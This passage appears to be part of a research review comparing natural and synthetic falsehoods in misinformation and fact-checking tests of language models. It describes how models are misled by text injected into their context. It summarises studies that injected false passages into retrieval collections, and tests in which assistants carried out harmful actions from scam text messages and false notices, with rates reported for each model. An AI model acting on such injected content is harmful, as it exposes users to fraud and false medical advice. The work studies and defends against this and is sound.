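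In the other experiment, they added the model's wrong answer after the passage, with the label "Unrelated text". On SQuAD, Llama 2 then repeated its wrong answer in 12.0 percent of cases, up from 0.4, and its correct answers fell from 90.3 to 77.3 percent. Across the datasets, repeated answers rose by an average of 7.9 points for the 7B model and 4.8 for the 70B version. The experiment lacks a control in which the added text is a wrong answer the model had not given, so it's unclear how much of the effect comes from memory and how much from placing any plausible answer just before the question.

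Parametric bias could matter in practice because real pages often contain old information. The researchers took questions whose answers change over time and searched the source web pages for the answers the models gave from memory. These answers appeared on 23 to 33 percent of pages, and 44 to 62 percent of those answers were wrong. So for roughly 10 to 21 percent of the questions, the page contained the model's own wrong answer.

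Tests with swapped names are badly suited to detecting a model's bias toward a remembered answer that appears in the passage, because the program that swaps the names removes the original answer wherever it occurs. Natural misinformation often mentions the accepted account in order to dismiss it. If the bias also protects correct memories, that mention would help a model resist the misinformation, and swapped passages would make models look easier to mislead than they are. Debunkings would be less effective at correcting a model that has learned a myth, because they repeat the myth. Kortukov and colleagues tested only wrong memories and true documents, so both effects are predictions.

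### Seven techniques on three datasets

Several techniques are meant to help models use context better, and CUB tests whether they work outside the conditions they were designed for. Hagström and colleagues tested seven of them on 11 models, from GPT-2 XL to GPT-4.1, though not every technique is compatible with every model.

Fine-tuning trains a model on a mixture of examples whose passage is relevant, irrelevant, false or missing. Prompting uses the best of about a dozen prompts for each model and dataset. A multi-agent technique has the model judge whether a passage is relevant, criticise its own first answer and revise it. PH3 switches off selected attention heads; one version favours the context and another favours memory. COIECD and ACD both compare the model's probabilities with and without the passage. COIECD aims to make models follow conflicting passages, while ACD aims to make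 them ignore irrelevant ones.

The three datasets are CounterFact, Natural Questions and DRUID. In the first two, the conflicting text contains a false answer, and the model earns a point on CUB's main score for repeating it, so a higher score means the model accepts false answers more often. The table shows percentage scores on conflicting text, first with the default prompt and then with the chosen prompt.

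| Model | CounterFact | Natural Questions | DRUID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 6.9B | 56.5 → 99.6 | 43.9 → 43.9 | 9.4 → 7.1 |
| Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | 4.9 → 95.3 | 59.9 → 59.9 | 43.2 → 48.7 |
| Command A | 100.0 → 92.8 | 62.7 → 62.7 | 57.3 → 64.4 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 2.6 → 100.0 | 54.7 → 47.0 | 51.8 → 44.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 25.7 → 95.6 | 54.2 → 49.2 | 47.0 → 60.7 |

Prompting brought most models close to a perfect score on CounterFact, but on the other two datasets it made little difference or lowered scores. Fine-tuning and the context-favouring version of PH3 also produced some of their largest gains on CounterFact. Hagström and colleagues conclude that simple synthetic data makes these techniques look more effective than they are.

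The researchers acknowledge that a poor default prompt explains some of the inflation. For most models, the default CounterFact prompt stated the false fact and then gave an unfinished sentence, with no instruction to use that statement. The default prompts for the other datasets included instructions and examples. A better prompt could therefore improve results much more on CounterFact, and the experiment can't show how much of the remaining difference comes from the synthetic text.

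The near-perfect scores are worrying for anyone testing resistance to false text. GPT-4.1 mini gave the true answer to 95.3 percent of the conflicting CounterFact items with the default prompt and to none with the chosen prompt. Its acceptance rate rose from 2.6 to 100 percent, although the model and the falsehoods stayed the same. An acceptance rate on such short statements means very little unless it is reported with the prompt.

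Techniques that reduce acceptance can also look more effective than they are. For the base version of Qwen2.5 32B, ACD cut acceptance from 77.6 to 2.3 percent on CounterFact and only from 66.7 to 56.1 percent on Natural Questions. The CounterFact results alone would suggest that ACD stops nearly all falsehoods, but the model still accepted most of those in the Wikipedia passages used for Natural Questions. ACD did reduce acceptance there, and the model's score on the original, true passages fell by only 1.6 points.

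Under the default prompts, the newer chat models in the table, apart from Command A, resisted false CounterFact sentences much better than false answers in Wikipedia passages. The two tests used different instructions, but the multi-agent technique offers a partial check because the models judge directly whether each context is relevant. Qwen2.5 32B Instruct judged only 20 percent of the false CounterFact sentences relevant, compared with 93 percent of the altered Wikipedia passages. The researchers noticed that models often dismissed a CounterFact sentence as irrelevant because it was false. A contradiction is probably easier to notice in a sentence of about 46 characters than in a passage of 1,810. But GPT-4.1 judged 82 percent of the CounterFact sentences and 83 percent of the Wikipedia passages relevant, so this difference doesn't appear in every model.

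The version of Natural Questions used here also contains synthetic falsehoods. The questions and the Wikipedia passages are real, but a language model usually supplied the false answers, and a program inserted them. In a manual check of 200 altered documents, the method had worked about 90 percent of the time. The gap between CounterFact and Natural Questions is therefore a gap between two kinds of synthetic falsehood, and it may have more to do with length and surrounding detail than with where the falsehoods came from.

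DRUID's evidence is natural, but most of its "conflicting" passages don't contradict the truth. CUB puts evidence in this category whenever its stance differs from the fact-checker's verdict, so all the insufficient evidence is included. Of the 2,479 passages in the category, 2,077 (84 percent) are insufficient, and for these the correct answer is "None". GPT-4.1's 47.0 percent on DRUID therefore mainly measures how often it recognises that it has too little evidence, and can't be compared with its 25.7 percent on CounterFact as a measure of how often it accepts falsehoods.

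CUB's other main finding is a trade-off between following relevant passages and ignoring irrelevant ones. On CounterFact, the context-favouring version of PH3 raised the base Qwen2.5 7B model's score from 36.0 to 96.3 percent on conflicting sentences, but lowered it from 79.0 to 16.7 percent on irrelevant ones, where the model should keep its original answer. The evidence is good on CounterFact and Natural Questions, which each have hundreds of irrelevant items. It is weaker on DRUID, which has only 17 in its test set, so a single passage changes the score by almost six points.

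### Natural falsehoods already in DRUID

None of these comparisons directly measures resistance to natural falsehoods. Kortukov and colleagues used true documents, and the false answers in CUB's first two datasets are synthetic. DRUID contains real text that supports false claims, but the published scores combine results on that text with results on other evidence.

CUB's breakdown of DRUID lists 367 passages that support a claim rated false or half true. At most 276 of these can concern half-true claims, so at least 91 support claims that fact-checkers rated false. In one conflicting item, the claim is that WikiLeaks published a list of people with illicit money in Swiss banks. The evidence looks like a fragment of a forwarded email and refers to an attached file with such a list.

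A tester could run models on these passages separately, with and without the evidence, at little cost. The margin of error on an acceptance rate would be about five percentage points with 367 items and about ten with 91. Someone would first have to check every passage for accuracy, because accurate text can support the true part of a half-true claim. Outright misinformation may also be scarce. Hagström and colleagues checked the sources against lists of questionable, conspiracy and satire websites and flagged only 3.5 percent of the evidence, although they could not assess the sources of another 26 percent.

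## Comparing results on misinformation tests

Synthetic falsehoods misled models more than natural ones in some misinformation tests, and less or about equally in others. Most of the evidence comes from three research projects. None tested the same false claim in both natural and synthetic versions, so the results depend heavily on how the researchers chose each set of texts and what they asked the models to do with it.

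### Paid workers and a rewriting program

Pan, Chen and colleagues (2021) compared false passages written by people with false passages written by a program in *CONTRAQA*. They paid Mechanical Turk workers a dollar per paragraph to write false versions of Wikipedia paragraphs from SQuAD. Workers had to make one more edit than the paragraph had sentences, rewrite at least half of one sentence, and change important details such as times, places or reasons. Each paragraph took five minutes on average.

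The program, BART-FG, hides one phrase and has a language model fill the gap with something different. It repeats this several times, so later changes can fit earlier ones. For example, after changing a Super Bowl's location from Santa Clara to Atlanta, it may change California to Georgia.

The workers' edits were often subtler. One worker changed the days Tesla worked from every day to "every day but Sunday", and another swapped "the former" and "the latter". In 2021 the researchers concluded that the program's text was generally less deceptive than the workers'. The paper's 2023 version, retitled *Attacking Open-domain Question Answering by Injecting Misinformation*, instead says the program's passages are as deceptive as human-written ones.

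The 2023 version added the false passages to a large collection of true ones. A search program found passages for each question, and DeBERTa, a Microsoft reading model, took its answer from them. Exact match is the percentage of answers identical to the reference answer.

| False passages added | Number | Exact match | Questions with the true passage in the top five results (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
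| None | 0 | 62.30 | 75.97 |
| Workers' edits | 2,023 | 58.16 | 74.21 |
| Program's edits to names | 18,233 | 48.74 | 48.88 |

The program's edits lowered DeBERTa's score by 13.6 points and the workers' edits by 4.1, but there were nine times as many of the program's passages. The last column suggests that a single false copy of a paragraph rarely pushed the original out of the top five results, whereas nine copies often did. Much of the larger drop therefore probably comes from DeBERTa not receiving the true passage, and is weak evidence of how convincing the false ones were.

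A better search method didn't reduce the harm from misinformation. ColBERT-V2, which uses a trained neural network to match passages to questions, scored higher on the clean collection (67.54) but dropped further, to 59.02 with the workers' edits and 46.41 with the program's edits. Pan and colleagues suggest that a more accurate search finds more false passages that look relevant.

The researchers also ran a test in which a model read, for each question, the true passage and three false versions of it. A worker wrote one false version, and the program BART-FG wrote two, one with changed names and one with other changed phrases. When the model answered wrongly, the researchers traced the answer to its passage. Most wrong answers came from the program's passages. But the program wrote two of the three false passages, so its passages would have caused about two thirds of the errors even if all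 three were equally deceptive. The result supports the claim that the workers had no advantage, but it doesn't show that the program was better.

Even this test may be unfair to the workers, who did not aim their edits at particular questions. Most SQuAD answers are names, dates or similar items, which are what the program replaces. The change to Tesla's working week can mislead a model only on questions about his working week. When the researchers aimed false passages at the test questions, DeBERTa's exact match in the search test fell to 29.52, a far bigger drop than any untargeted edit caused.

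People struggled with the four-passage test too. On 500 questions, crowd workers matched the reference answer 69.1 percent of the time, compared with 86.6 percent when the three extra passages were irrelevant rather than false. DeBERTa fell from 87.3 to 75.0 percent. If every false passage changed the answer, a reader who picked a passage at random would be right only a quarter of the time. Many of the false passages must therefore have left the answer unchanged or been easy to spot.

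The workers wrote their edits to order, so the edits are not natural misinformation. The workers had to fill a quota of errors, whereas somebody who misremembers a date makes one mistake. The example in their instructions turns Super Bowl 50 into the 48th Super Bowl and the first ever played in the United States, a combination of errors nobody is likely to make by accident. The experiment therefore compares two ways of making synthetic falsehoods, and the reading models it tests are now mainly of historical interest.

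### Altered hospital notes and Reddit myths

The Mount Sinai study, by Mahmud Omar and colleagues in *The Lancet Digital Health*, includes natural falsehoods, but sources differ on its size. Mount Sinai's press release describes nine models and more than a million prompts, while University of Nebraska Medical Center's *Large language models and misinformation*, which reposts a text from *The Lancet*, gives 20 models and 3.4 million prompts. The paper's title in the press release also differs slightly from the published one, so the press office probably worked from an earlier draft. The larger figures are the ones to cite.

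Dennstädt reports in *Medical False Statements* that, with neutral prompts, models accepted 46.1 percent of the false recommendations in altered hospital notes and about 8.9 percent of the Reddit myths. Reuters gives figures of almost 47 percent and 9 percent, citing one of the study's leaders, and roughly 32 percent overall. Models also rarely accepted the falsehoods in the third set of texts, invented clinical scenarios that physicians had validated. If the overall figure pools all the prompts, hospital notes probably supplied more than half of them. The same models would have had a different overall rate on a different mix of texts.

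The number of prompts also makes the results look more precise than they are. *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation*, a summary of the study for health managers, explains that physicians chose 140 Reddit myths from more than 760 posts. Even millions of prompts can't show how models would respond to other myths. Another 140 posts chosen in the same way could plausibly give a rate up to about five points higher or lower. The 37-point gap between the notes and the posts is still far too large to be due to chance in sampling.

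Synthetic origin doesn't explain the gap by itself. The clinical scenarios were entirely synthetic, but models rejected most of their false claims. The altered notes were real documents except for one recommendation that physicians had inserted, and they had the highest acceptance rate.

The study's leaders favour register as the explanation. Eyal Klang said in the press release that how a claim is written affects these models more than whether it is correct. *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation* treats the result as evidence of "clinical language shielding", in which medical wording makes a false claim seem credible. The clinical scenarios do not easily fit a simple version of this theory, since they were medical texts too.

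The false claims also differed between the sets, judging by the published examples, although Dennstädt writes that the notes contained the same or similar false information as the posts. The Reddit myths included the benefits of rectal garlic and the idea that certain foods are equivalent to prescription blood thinners. The notes included advice to avoid citrus before laboratory tests and to dissolve a laxative in hot water to activate its ingredients. A model may have learned the rebuttal of a popular myth in training, but probably nobody has published a rebuttal of the laxative advice, which also sounds like something a pharmacist might say.

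Finding one bad recommendation among many good ones in a discharge note is probably also harder than judging a post about a single myth. The neutral prompt asked models to identify medically incorrect or fabricated information, so a model that missed the false line counted as having accepted it. Part of the 46.1 percent may therefore reflect models overlooking the false line rather than trusting doctors.

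The best evidence on wording comes from prompts that added an argument to the same claim. Adding a statement that an experienced senior clinician had confirmed the claim raised acceptance for the hospital notes and the clinical scenarios. Acceptance of the Reddit myths did not change materially, although at 8.9 percent it could have risen a great deal. This pattern fits an explanation based on familiarity, in which an endorsement can change a model's answer when the model is uncertain but has little effect on a myth it has learned to reject. Familiarity and the difficulty of the claims probably account for much of the gap, and authoritative wording adds to it when a model hasn't learned enough to judge the claim.

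HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren't immune to medical misinformation* explains that researchers presented each case once neutrally and ten times with a named logical fallacy. Most of the fallacies made the models less likely to accept the misinformation. An appeal to popularity, such as saying that many people support the claim, reduced overall acceptance from nearly a third to about an eighth. The models may have become more suspicious rather than better at judging claims, since all of the study's prompts contained misinformation and an obviously bad argument may itself be a hint that something is wrong.

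Results also varied widely between models. GPT-4o accepted 10.6 percent of the false claims overall, while Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, accepted more than 60 percent. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters averaged above 45 percent, and those with more than 30 billion usually stayed below 25 percent. MediPhi, a medical model, accepted none of the false claims because it refused to answer almost everything. The 20-model average is a poor guide for a hospital choosing a model today because it includes many small models and none of the current leading ones.

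### Generated stories that turned out to be true

In the Mount Sinai study, the less natural text had the higher acceptance rate. Kanaan and colleagues at first seemed to find something similar. They had four language models write 10,794 misleading stories about recent events in elections, public services, health, finance and education. GPT-4o-mini scored each story for credibility and for whether people would share it, and the researchers used these scores to select 8,201 stories. Three models then used the seven-point credibility scale to rate 250 of the stories and 250 genuine items that were based on guidance from public agencies.

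The models rated the genuine items only slightly higher, by 0.38 points for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.61 for Gemma 2 27B and 0.62 for GPT-OSS-20B. The gap was much wider with archived misinformation, when models rated 466 news items from the Associated Press and National Public Radio and 490 false claims from fact-checking sites. It was 2.18 points for Llama, 2.09 for Gemma and 2.43 for GPT-4o-mini.

The audit of 150 stories described earlier rules out concluding from these figures that models are much worse at spotting synthetic misinformation. The annotators found no verifiably false stories, so the share of false stories is unlikely to exceed 2.5 percent. They often disagreed about whether a story was true or unverifiable, which makes the split between those groups (114 and 28) unreliable, but they agreed completely about which stories were problematic. All eight misleading stories contained a made-up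 statistic that the researchers had introduced through the prompt.

The generators often wrote accurate-sounding news or advice. In one story, transit agencies were adding buses on routes to polling places. In another, hospitals had issued corrections after scammers sent patients fake links. More than half of the kept stories contained at least two warnings about scams.

The automatic filter contributed to the problem. When the researchers held the topic and event constant, GPT-4o-mini accepted 90 percent of third-person reports but only 45 percent of texts that gave the reader instructions. On a five-point scale, two human annotators rated the stories it had accepted only 0.29 points more trustworthy than those it had rejected. Asking a model whether a falsehood is believable is therefore a poor way to select test items, and it doesn't check whether the item is false.

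The two comparisons also used different genuine texts, so the gaps start from different baselines. Gemma's average score was 6.55 for the agency guidance but only 4.76 for the news items. Its average was 5.94 for the generated stories and 2.67 for the archived false claims. Most of the contrast comes from the low scores it gave those claims.

Kanaan and colleagues think that recognition is part of the reason, since the archived claims or their rebuttals may have been in the models' training data. As a partial check, they removed every claim that contained quoted speech, an attribution such as "says X" or the name of an American politician, and the gaps changed by at most 0.04 points. This makes it unlikely that fact-checkers' formatting revealed which claims were false. The models could still have recognised the remaining claims from training, because a viral rumour can be recognisable without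 any of these features.

Real and generated texts also took different forms. The researchers defined ten common types of false claim and counted them in fact-checking archives from 2023 and 2024. The most common type, a claim that a picture or video shows a particular event, made up 14.9 percent of the 2024 claims. Official announcements, new rules and free benefits together made up less than 1 percent, yet most of the generated texts were written in the style of such announcements.

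When synthetic text was actually false, Gemma distinguished it from genuine text better than it did archived misinformation. In an earlier experiment, the researchers wrote 20 false notices that told readers to do something and warned them of the consequences if they didn't. Gemma rated these notices at 3.95 on average and genuine ones at 6.85, a gap of 2.90 points, compared with 2.09 on archived misinformation. Twenty notices is a small sample, but Gemma's gap on the other synthetic text was only 0.61, a difference large enough to suggest that knowing a text is synthetic tells us little about how well a model will rate it.

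### Acting on constructed notices and real attacks

Gemma still acted on notices it had rated as doubtful. Human graders found that its replies went along with the claim in 14 of those 20 false notices. The main experiment tested actions on a larger scale, using the 196 false notices described earlier under scoring. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini wrote them, this time with instructions to address the reader and make a specific request. Of these notices, 79 contain requests for passwords, codes or payments, and 117 contain false information about schedules, places or procedures.

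The automatic filter would have ruined this test too. It rejected all 400 consumer finance notices and 399 of the 400 disaster relief notices, presumably because they looked like scams. The researchers used the first 45 of each anyway, under a rule they had set before testing any models.

They also collected 204 real attacks and placed them in synthetic situations. Of these, 100 were smishing messages (fraudulent text messages) that people had received, and 104 came from an archive of fact-checked claims. One text message said a shipment had been sent back and gave a link for rescheduling delivery. The researchers replaced the link with a harmless one, and a model wrote a user's request for the assistant to open it and submit the form.

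The table shows how often each model carried out the harmful action, in percent. In the last three columns, the model had to rate the message's credibility before receiving the request.

| Model | Constructed notices, no rating | Constructed notices | Fact-checked claims | Text messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98 | 75 | 72 | 83 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 91 | 83 | 89 | 87 |
| Qwen3 14B | 99 | 99 | 98 | 97 |
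| Gemma 2 27B | 97 | 72 | 80 | 79 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 48 | 29 | 45 | 5 |

Averaged over the five models, the rate was about 72 percent for constructed notices, 77 percent for fact-checked claims and 70 percent for text messages. Neither difference from the constructed notices was statistically significant. Kanaan and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't prove the sources are equivalent. Given the results, the rate for constructed notices could be up to 11 points below the rate for fact-checked claims, or up to 7 points above the rate for text messages.

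The results for individual models are less reassuring. Qwen acted on nearly everything, so its results could show little difference between sources. Gemini, the most cautious of the five, acted on 45 percent of the fact-checked claims but only 5 percent of the text messages. A developer who tested Gemini only on constructed notices would have overestimated its risk from text-message fraud almost sixfold and underestimated its risk from the other attacks.

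Gemini's rate on the constructed notices also depends on the mixture of topics. It refused all 79 requests involving credentials or payments, but acted on 48 percent of the 117 notices about schedules and procedures. Its overall rate of 29 percent falls between the rates for the two types of real attack partly because the researchers happened to include the two kinds of notice in those proportions.

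The fact-checked claims were also an imperfect sample of attacks. Two of the researchers checked 50 of them and found that only 30 contained a concrete instruction. On those 30, the average rate of harmful action was 79 percent. Only about 2 percent of the false claims in the wider archive include a request for the reader to do anything, so anyone who wants to test actions will probably need synthetic notices.

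The models took fewer harmful actions when they were asked to rate a message's credibility. Without that question, the rate of harmful actions on the constructed notices rose by 15 percentage points on average, and Gemini's rose from 29 to 48 percent. The increase was 27 points for notices about credentials and payments but only 7 for those about schedules and procedures. A rating question can make a model notice that a request for a password is suspicious, but it can't help it determine whether a meeting has moved. Few users ask an assistant to rate a message before acting on it, so the results without the rating question are the better guide to ordinary use.

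### Training on generated notices

Synthetic falsehoods can be useful for training even when they are a poor measure of how models behave. In a commentary quoted by HealthExec, Sander van der Linden and Yara Kyrychenko respond to the Mount Sinai study by suggesting fine-tuning models on false health claims to help them recognise misinformation. Kanaan and colleagues took a more direct approach, training each of two small models on 249 generated false notices, for which the correct response was to do nothing and explain why, and 249 genuine notices, for which it was to carry out the request. They also trained a control version of each model on genuine notices only, then tested all the versions on the 204 real attacks.

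The first three columns of figures show the percentage of real attacks on which a model took the harmful action. The last column shows the percentage of genuine requests it completed correctly after the full training. Before any training, both models completed 97.5 percent of these requests correctly.

| Model and condition | Untrained | Control | Full training | Genuine requests after full training |
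|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, rating first | 77.5 | 97.2 | 27.3 | 96.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no rating | 92.2 | 97.9 | 70.9 | 99.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B, rating first | 86.8 | 98.7 | 15.5 | 83.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B, no rating | 93.6 | 98.7 | 43.8 | 99.0 |

Kanaan and colleagues report that when the models rated each message first, training on synthetic notices reduced harmful actions on real ones by 69.9 points for Llama and 83.2 for Gemma, compared with the control versions. But the control training had made both models more willing to act on anything, including attacks. Compared with the untrained models, the reductions are 50.2 and 71.3 points. The comparison with the control isolates the effect of the false notices, but the smaller figures are more relevant to someone deciding whether to train a model they already use.

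The models became better at telling genuine requests from those they should not act on, not just more reluctant to act. With completed genuine requests counted as hits and harmful actions as false alarms, $d'$ rose from about 1.2 to 2.4 for Llama and from 0.8 to 2.0 for Gemma. Gemma still failed to complete about one genuine request in six. The short warning that Kanaan and colleagues gave Gemini brought no such improvement.

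Without the rating question, the models kept almost all of their usefulness but lost much of their protection. Llama still acted on 70.9 percent of the attacks, and its results varied so much between the three training runs that the researchers could not rule out that it did no better than the control. When the trained models rated messages first, adding a warning with examples reduced harmful actions further, to 12.9 percent for Llama and 7.4 percent for Gemma. However, the models then completed only 76.0 and 71.6 percent of genuine requests, and the researchers advise against the combination.

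It isn't clear exactly what the models learned. In one training pair, the false notice announces that a university is closing and that students will lose their financial aid unless they reapply by 5 p.m. The genuine notice says that registration is open for a volunteer fair. A model could tell these apart by noticing the threat and the deadline, without considering whether either notice is true. Real scams often contain threats and deadlines, so this shortcut would work on them, but it would also block a genuine warning about an urgent deadline. The tests used the same four tools as the training, so they don't show whether the models would also be cautious when taking other kinds of action.

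### Why the direction changes

The way falsehoods were selected explains a good deal of the conflict between results. Fact-checkers' archives contain claims that someone has already refuted, and physicians picked the Reddit myths because they could identify them as false. Such falsehoods are likely to be easier than average for a model to reject. Among synthetic falsehoods, a credibility filter removes texts that look like scams, and a physician who knows what a discharge note should contain can insert a very subtle error. These choices would affect acceptance rates even if a text's authorship had no effect on how models responded.

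Researchers who compare synthetic falsehoods with a fixed set of natural ones could also find either kind more convincing, depending on how many rounds of fabricated evidence support the synthetic ones. In experiments by Wan and colleagues, GPT-5 rejected 95.3 percent of subtle distortions when it saw no evidence for them, but only 38.8 percent after the first round of fabricated evidence and 24.6 percent after the fifth.

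Judgements and actions diverge because they depend on different things. Kanaan and colleagues had GPT-4o add spelling mistakes, generic greetings and urgent capitals to 395 messages without changing what the messages claimed or asked for. Credibility ratings fell by 0.96 points on the seven-point scale, but harmful actions fell by only 4.8 percentage points. Removing the user's explicit request, as described earlier, affected actions much more. The type of action also mattered. Gemini gave the notices about schedules and procedures an average credibility of 1.70 but acted on nearly half of them.

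The models rated the constructed notices 1.06 points more credible than the text messages from real attacks, probably because the notices were better written, but acted on both about equally often on average. *When Helpfulness Backfires* found a related gap between knowledge and action in medicine, where models complied with requests for false information even when they knew enough to recognise the error.

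The Mount Sinai study tested only whether models could identify false recommendations when asked to look for them, and they failed to flag 46.1 percent. A model that summarises discharge notes for patients is not instructed to look for errors. It might copy the advice about cold milk more often than that figure suggests, or leave it out because the summary has no room for it. To measure this, a hospital would have to count the false recommendations in the summaries themselves.

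## Comparing results on fact-checking tests

Models usually do worse at checking claims that people really made than at checking claims written for a test. This pattern is more consistent than any in the misinformation tests, but it doesn't mean real falsehoods are more convincing, because real claims often come with weaker evidence. Datasets of real claims also tend to allow more verdicts and to contain far more false claims than true ones, which makes their scores hard to compare with those from other datasets.

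### From Wikipedia sentences to published fact-checks

In *FEVER*, Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) had annotators alter sentences from Wikipedia to produce 185,445 short claims. Some alterations rephrased a fact, while others changed its meaning, as in the false claim that Telemundo is an English-language television network. Annotators who didn't know which sentence a claim came from then judged whether Wikipedia supported it, refuted it or didn't contain enough information to do either.

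Early systems did poorly. The best that Thorne and colleagues built chose the right verdict for 50.91 percent of claims, but for only 31.87 percent when it also had to find the right evidence. Later that year, the best entry in *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (2018) reached 64.21 percent on the stricter measure. Verdicts alone were a weak test because annotators had phrased true and false claims differently. Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay (2021) point out in *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence* that a model could do unexpectedly well without using any evidence.

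To avoid artificial claims altogether, Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos (2023) built *AVeriTeC* from 4,568 claims that 50 fact-checking organisations had already investigated. Annotators broke each investigation into questions, answered them from web pages and chose a verdict. Unlike FEVER, *AVeriTeC* has a verdict for conflicting or cherry-picked evidence. Agreement on the verdicts was only a little lower than for FEVER (a kappa of 0.62 compared with 0.68).

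### Claims that nothing refutes

False claims in FEVER began as sentences from Wikipedia, so Wikipedia usually contains the fact that refutes them. Real misinformation tends to spread where credible information is scarce, so often nothing refutes it directly, as with the claim about sharks and COVID-19 vaccines. Glockner and colleagues argue that in such cases fact-checkers need to know what the claim is based on. One false claim, for example, was that a protest in Holland opposed COVID-19 measures, when it was really about gas extraction. A report on the gas protest refutes the claim only if the reader knows that both are about the same event.

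Glockner and colleagues call this knowledge a source guarantee. A system that searches with only the words of the claim can't obtain it, because the claim and the true report are about different things. Matching the two would require already knowing that the claim was false.

To see how often this matters, they read the fact-checks of 100 false or mostly false claims from PolitiFact and Snopes, and set aside 25 that involved material such as doctored images or scam pages. Fact-checkers had refuted only 20 of the other 75 with evidence that directly contradicted the claim. In 35 cases they refuted the claimant's reasoning, and in 14 they showed that the source was not credible, such as a satirical article behind the claim that a terrorist in Barcelona was Barack Obama's cousin. In five cases the fact-checkers noted that no trusted evidence supported the claim, and in one they relied on experts.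 Because the sample is small, the true share of claims that direct evidence can refute could be from about 18 to 38 percent, but it is very unlikely to be a majority.

They also surveyed 16 fact-checking datasets. Six contained false claims that someone had generated or paraphrased, so refuting evidence existed. None of the ten with real misinformation had evidence that was both sufficient for a verdict and not leaked from the fact-check itself.

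Their conclusion that automated systems cannot refute most misinformation was too strong, even as a forecast. It applies to systems that see only the claim's text. A model that can browse may be able to trace a quotation to its source, and AVeriTeC helps by giving each claim's speaker, publisher and date. Their argument about evidence has held up better. A model that fails to refute a real claim may have had no evidence against it, whereas a model that fails on FEVER has usually missed or misread a sentence it could have found.

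### Real and synthetic edits in VitaminC

Schuster and colleagues' VitaminC dataset allows a closer comparison because it contains both real and synthetic edits to Wikipedia. They gathered about 200 million real revisions and used a classifier to find likely changes of fact, and annotators confirmed 107,056 of these. Other annotators then wrote claims that one version of the sentence supported and the other, where possible, refuted. For example, one revision raised the sales figure for Toyota's Prius cars from 4.7 million to 5.264 million, and an annotator wrote the claim that Prius sold less than 5 million units.

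For the synthetic part, annotators started from FEVER claims and edited the evidence so that it supported a false claim or no longer supported a true one. Annotators wrote the claims in both parts, so only the origin of the evidence differs. The table shows the accuracy of ALBERT-xlarge, a language model from the period, after training on different datasets.

| Training data | Real revisions (%) | Synthetic revisions (%) | FEVER (%) |
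|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 58.56 | 84.22 | 96.47 |
| VitaminC | 88.64 | 93.84 | 75.99 |
| VitaminC and FEVER | 88.87 | 94.01 | 96.05 |

Schuster and colleagues conclude that real revisions are the hardest to check claims against. The model trained only on FEVER scored 25.7 points lower on real revisions than on synthetic ones, but the synthetic ones were based on FEVER claims and so resembled its training data. Training on VitaminC as well reduced the gap to 5.1 points, so most of the original gap came from the model's unfamiliarity with real revisions.

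The two parts also contain different verdicts. About 21 percent of the real test items have the answer "not enough information", and none of the synthetic ones do. Even if the model trained on FEVER got all of these wrong, its accuracy on the other real items would be only 74.2 percent, ten points below its synthetic score. For the model trained on both datasets, these items would account for the whole gap if it answered about 70 percent of them correctly.

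Numbers may also make real revisions harder. *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (2026) reports that about 47 percent of these revisions change a number, and that the annotators avoided copying exact values into the claims. A model that reads "5.264 million" therefore has to recognize that this is not less than 5 million. Testing whether human editing itself makes a difference would require comparing real and synthetic edits to the same kind of fact.

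There is better evidence that training on artificial edits does not prepare a model for real ones. PAWS is a set of sentence pairs made by swapping words and by translating sentences into another language and back. A model trained on PAWS had an F1 score (which penalises both missed cases and false alarms) of 93.42 on PAWS, but only 60.48 at spotting which Wikipedia revisions changed a fact. On the same Wikipedia task, measuring only how much of the text had changed scored 63.56, and a model trained on real revisions scored 83.18. Some of the drop may be because the PAWS task is slightly different: judging whether two sentences mean the same thing.

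A model scores on VitaminC by following whichever version of the evidence it is given, and many of the revisions are ordinary updates, like the one to the Prius sales figure. VitaminC therefore does not test resistance to misinformation.

### Recent models on both kinds of claim

Three projects from 2025 and 2026 tested the same system on real claims and on claims written for a test.

| System | Written for a test | Real claims (AVeriTeC) |
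|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B with annotated evidence, accuracy | 81.0% (FEVER) | 65.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash agent, accuracy | 90% (FEVER) | 73% |
| GPT-4.1 without evidence, AUC | 0.908 (CounterFact) | 0.767 |

The Qwen results come from Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* They first gave the model evidence that human annotators had selected, so that it hardly had to search. It scored 65.0 percent on AVeriTeC, slightly below the 66 percent it would have scored by calling every claim refuted. Giving that same answer every time would score only about a third on their FEVER sample, which had equal numbers of each verdict. When they averaged accuracy over AVeriTeC's four verdicts, so that each counted equally, the model scored 57.6 percent, compared with 25 percent for calling every claim refuted. The model was therefore using the evidence, which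 can't be seen from plain accuracy alone.

Another six points of the AVeriTeC shortfall came from the system's safeguards. A program replaced the model's verdict with "not enough information" unless the model had marked a passage that supported that verdict. In one FEVER case, the model correctly refuted a claim about Labor Day in its written reasoning but entered "supported" as its verdict. The program found no supporting passage and changed the verdict to "not enough information", so the final answer was still wrong.

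Pavlíček and colleagues then had the system search full collections of documents, and accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points. In the Wikipedia set, the losses were on claims that Wikipedia does not settle. Many of these had been easy before because the small collection contained nothing on their subject. On AVeriTeC, the archive often lacked the evidence, and only 39 of the 99 claims whose annotations cited web pages had every cited page in the archive. This missing evidence is a milder form of the problem that Glockner and colleagues described.

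The Gemini result in *Truth Sleuth and Trend Bender* (2025) excludes claims with unsettled or conflicting evidence, which makes the two datasets easier to compare. But it covers only 50 claims from FEVER and 55 from AVeriTeC, so the true gap could be from about 3 to 31 points.

In *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval*, Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues (2026) gave models claims to check without any evidence. GPT-4.1 had an AUC of 0.995 on claims made from the template "The city of [city] is in [country]", 0.908 on CounterFact and 0.767 on AVeriTeC. Vazhentsev and colleagues consider the rule-made datasets largely saturated and suspect contamination. The city claims are clearly saturated, but CounterFact can still separate models, since Llama 3.1 8B reached only 0.754 on it.

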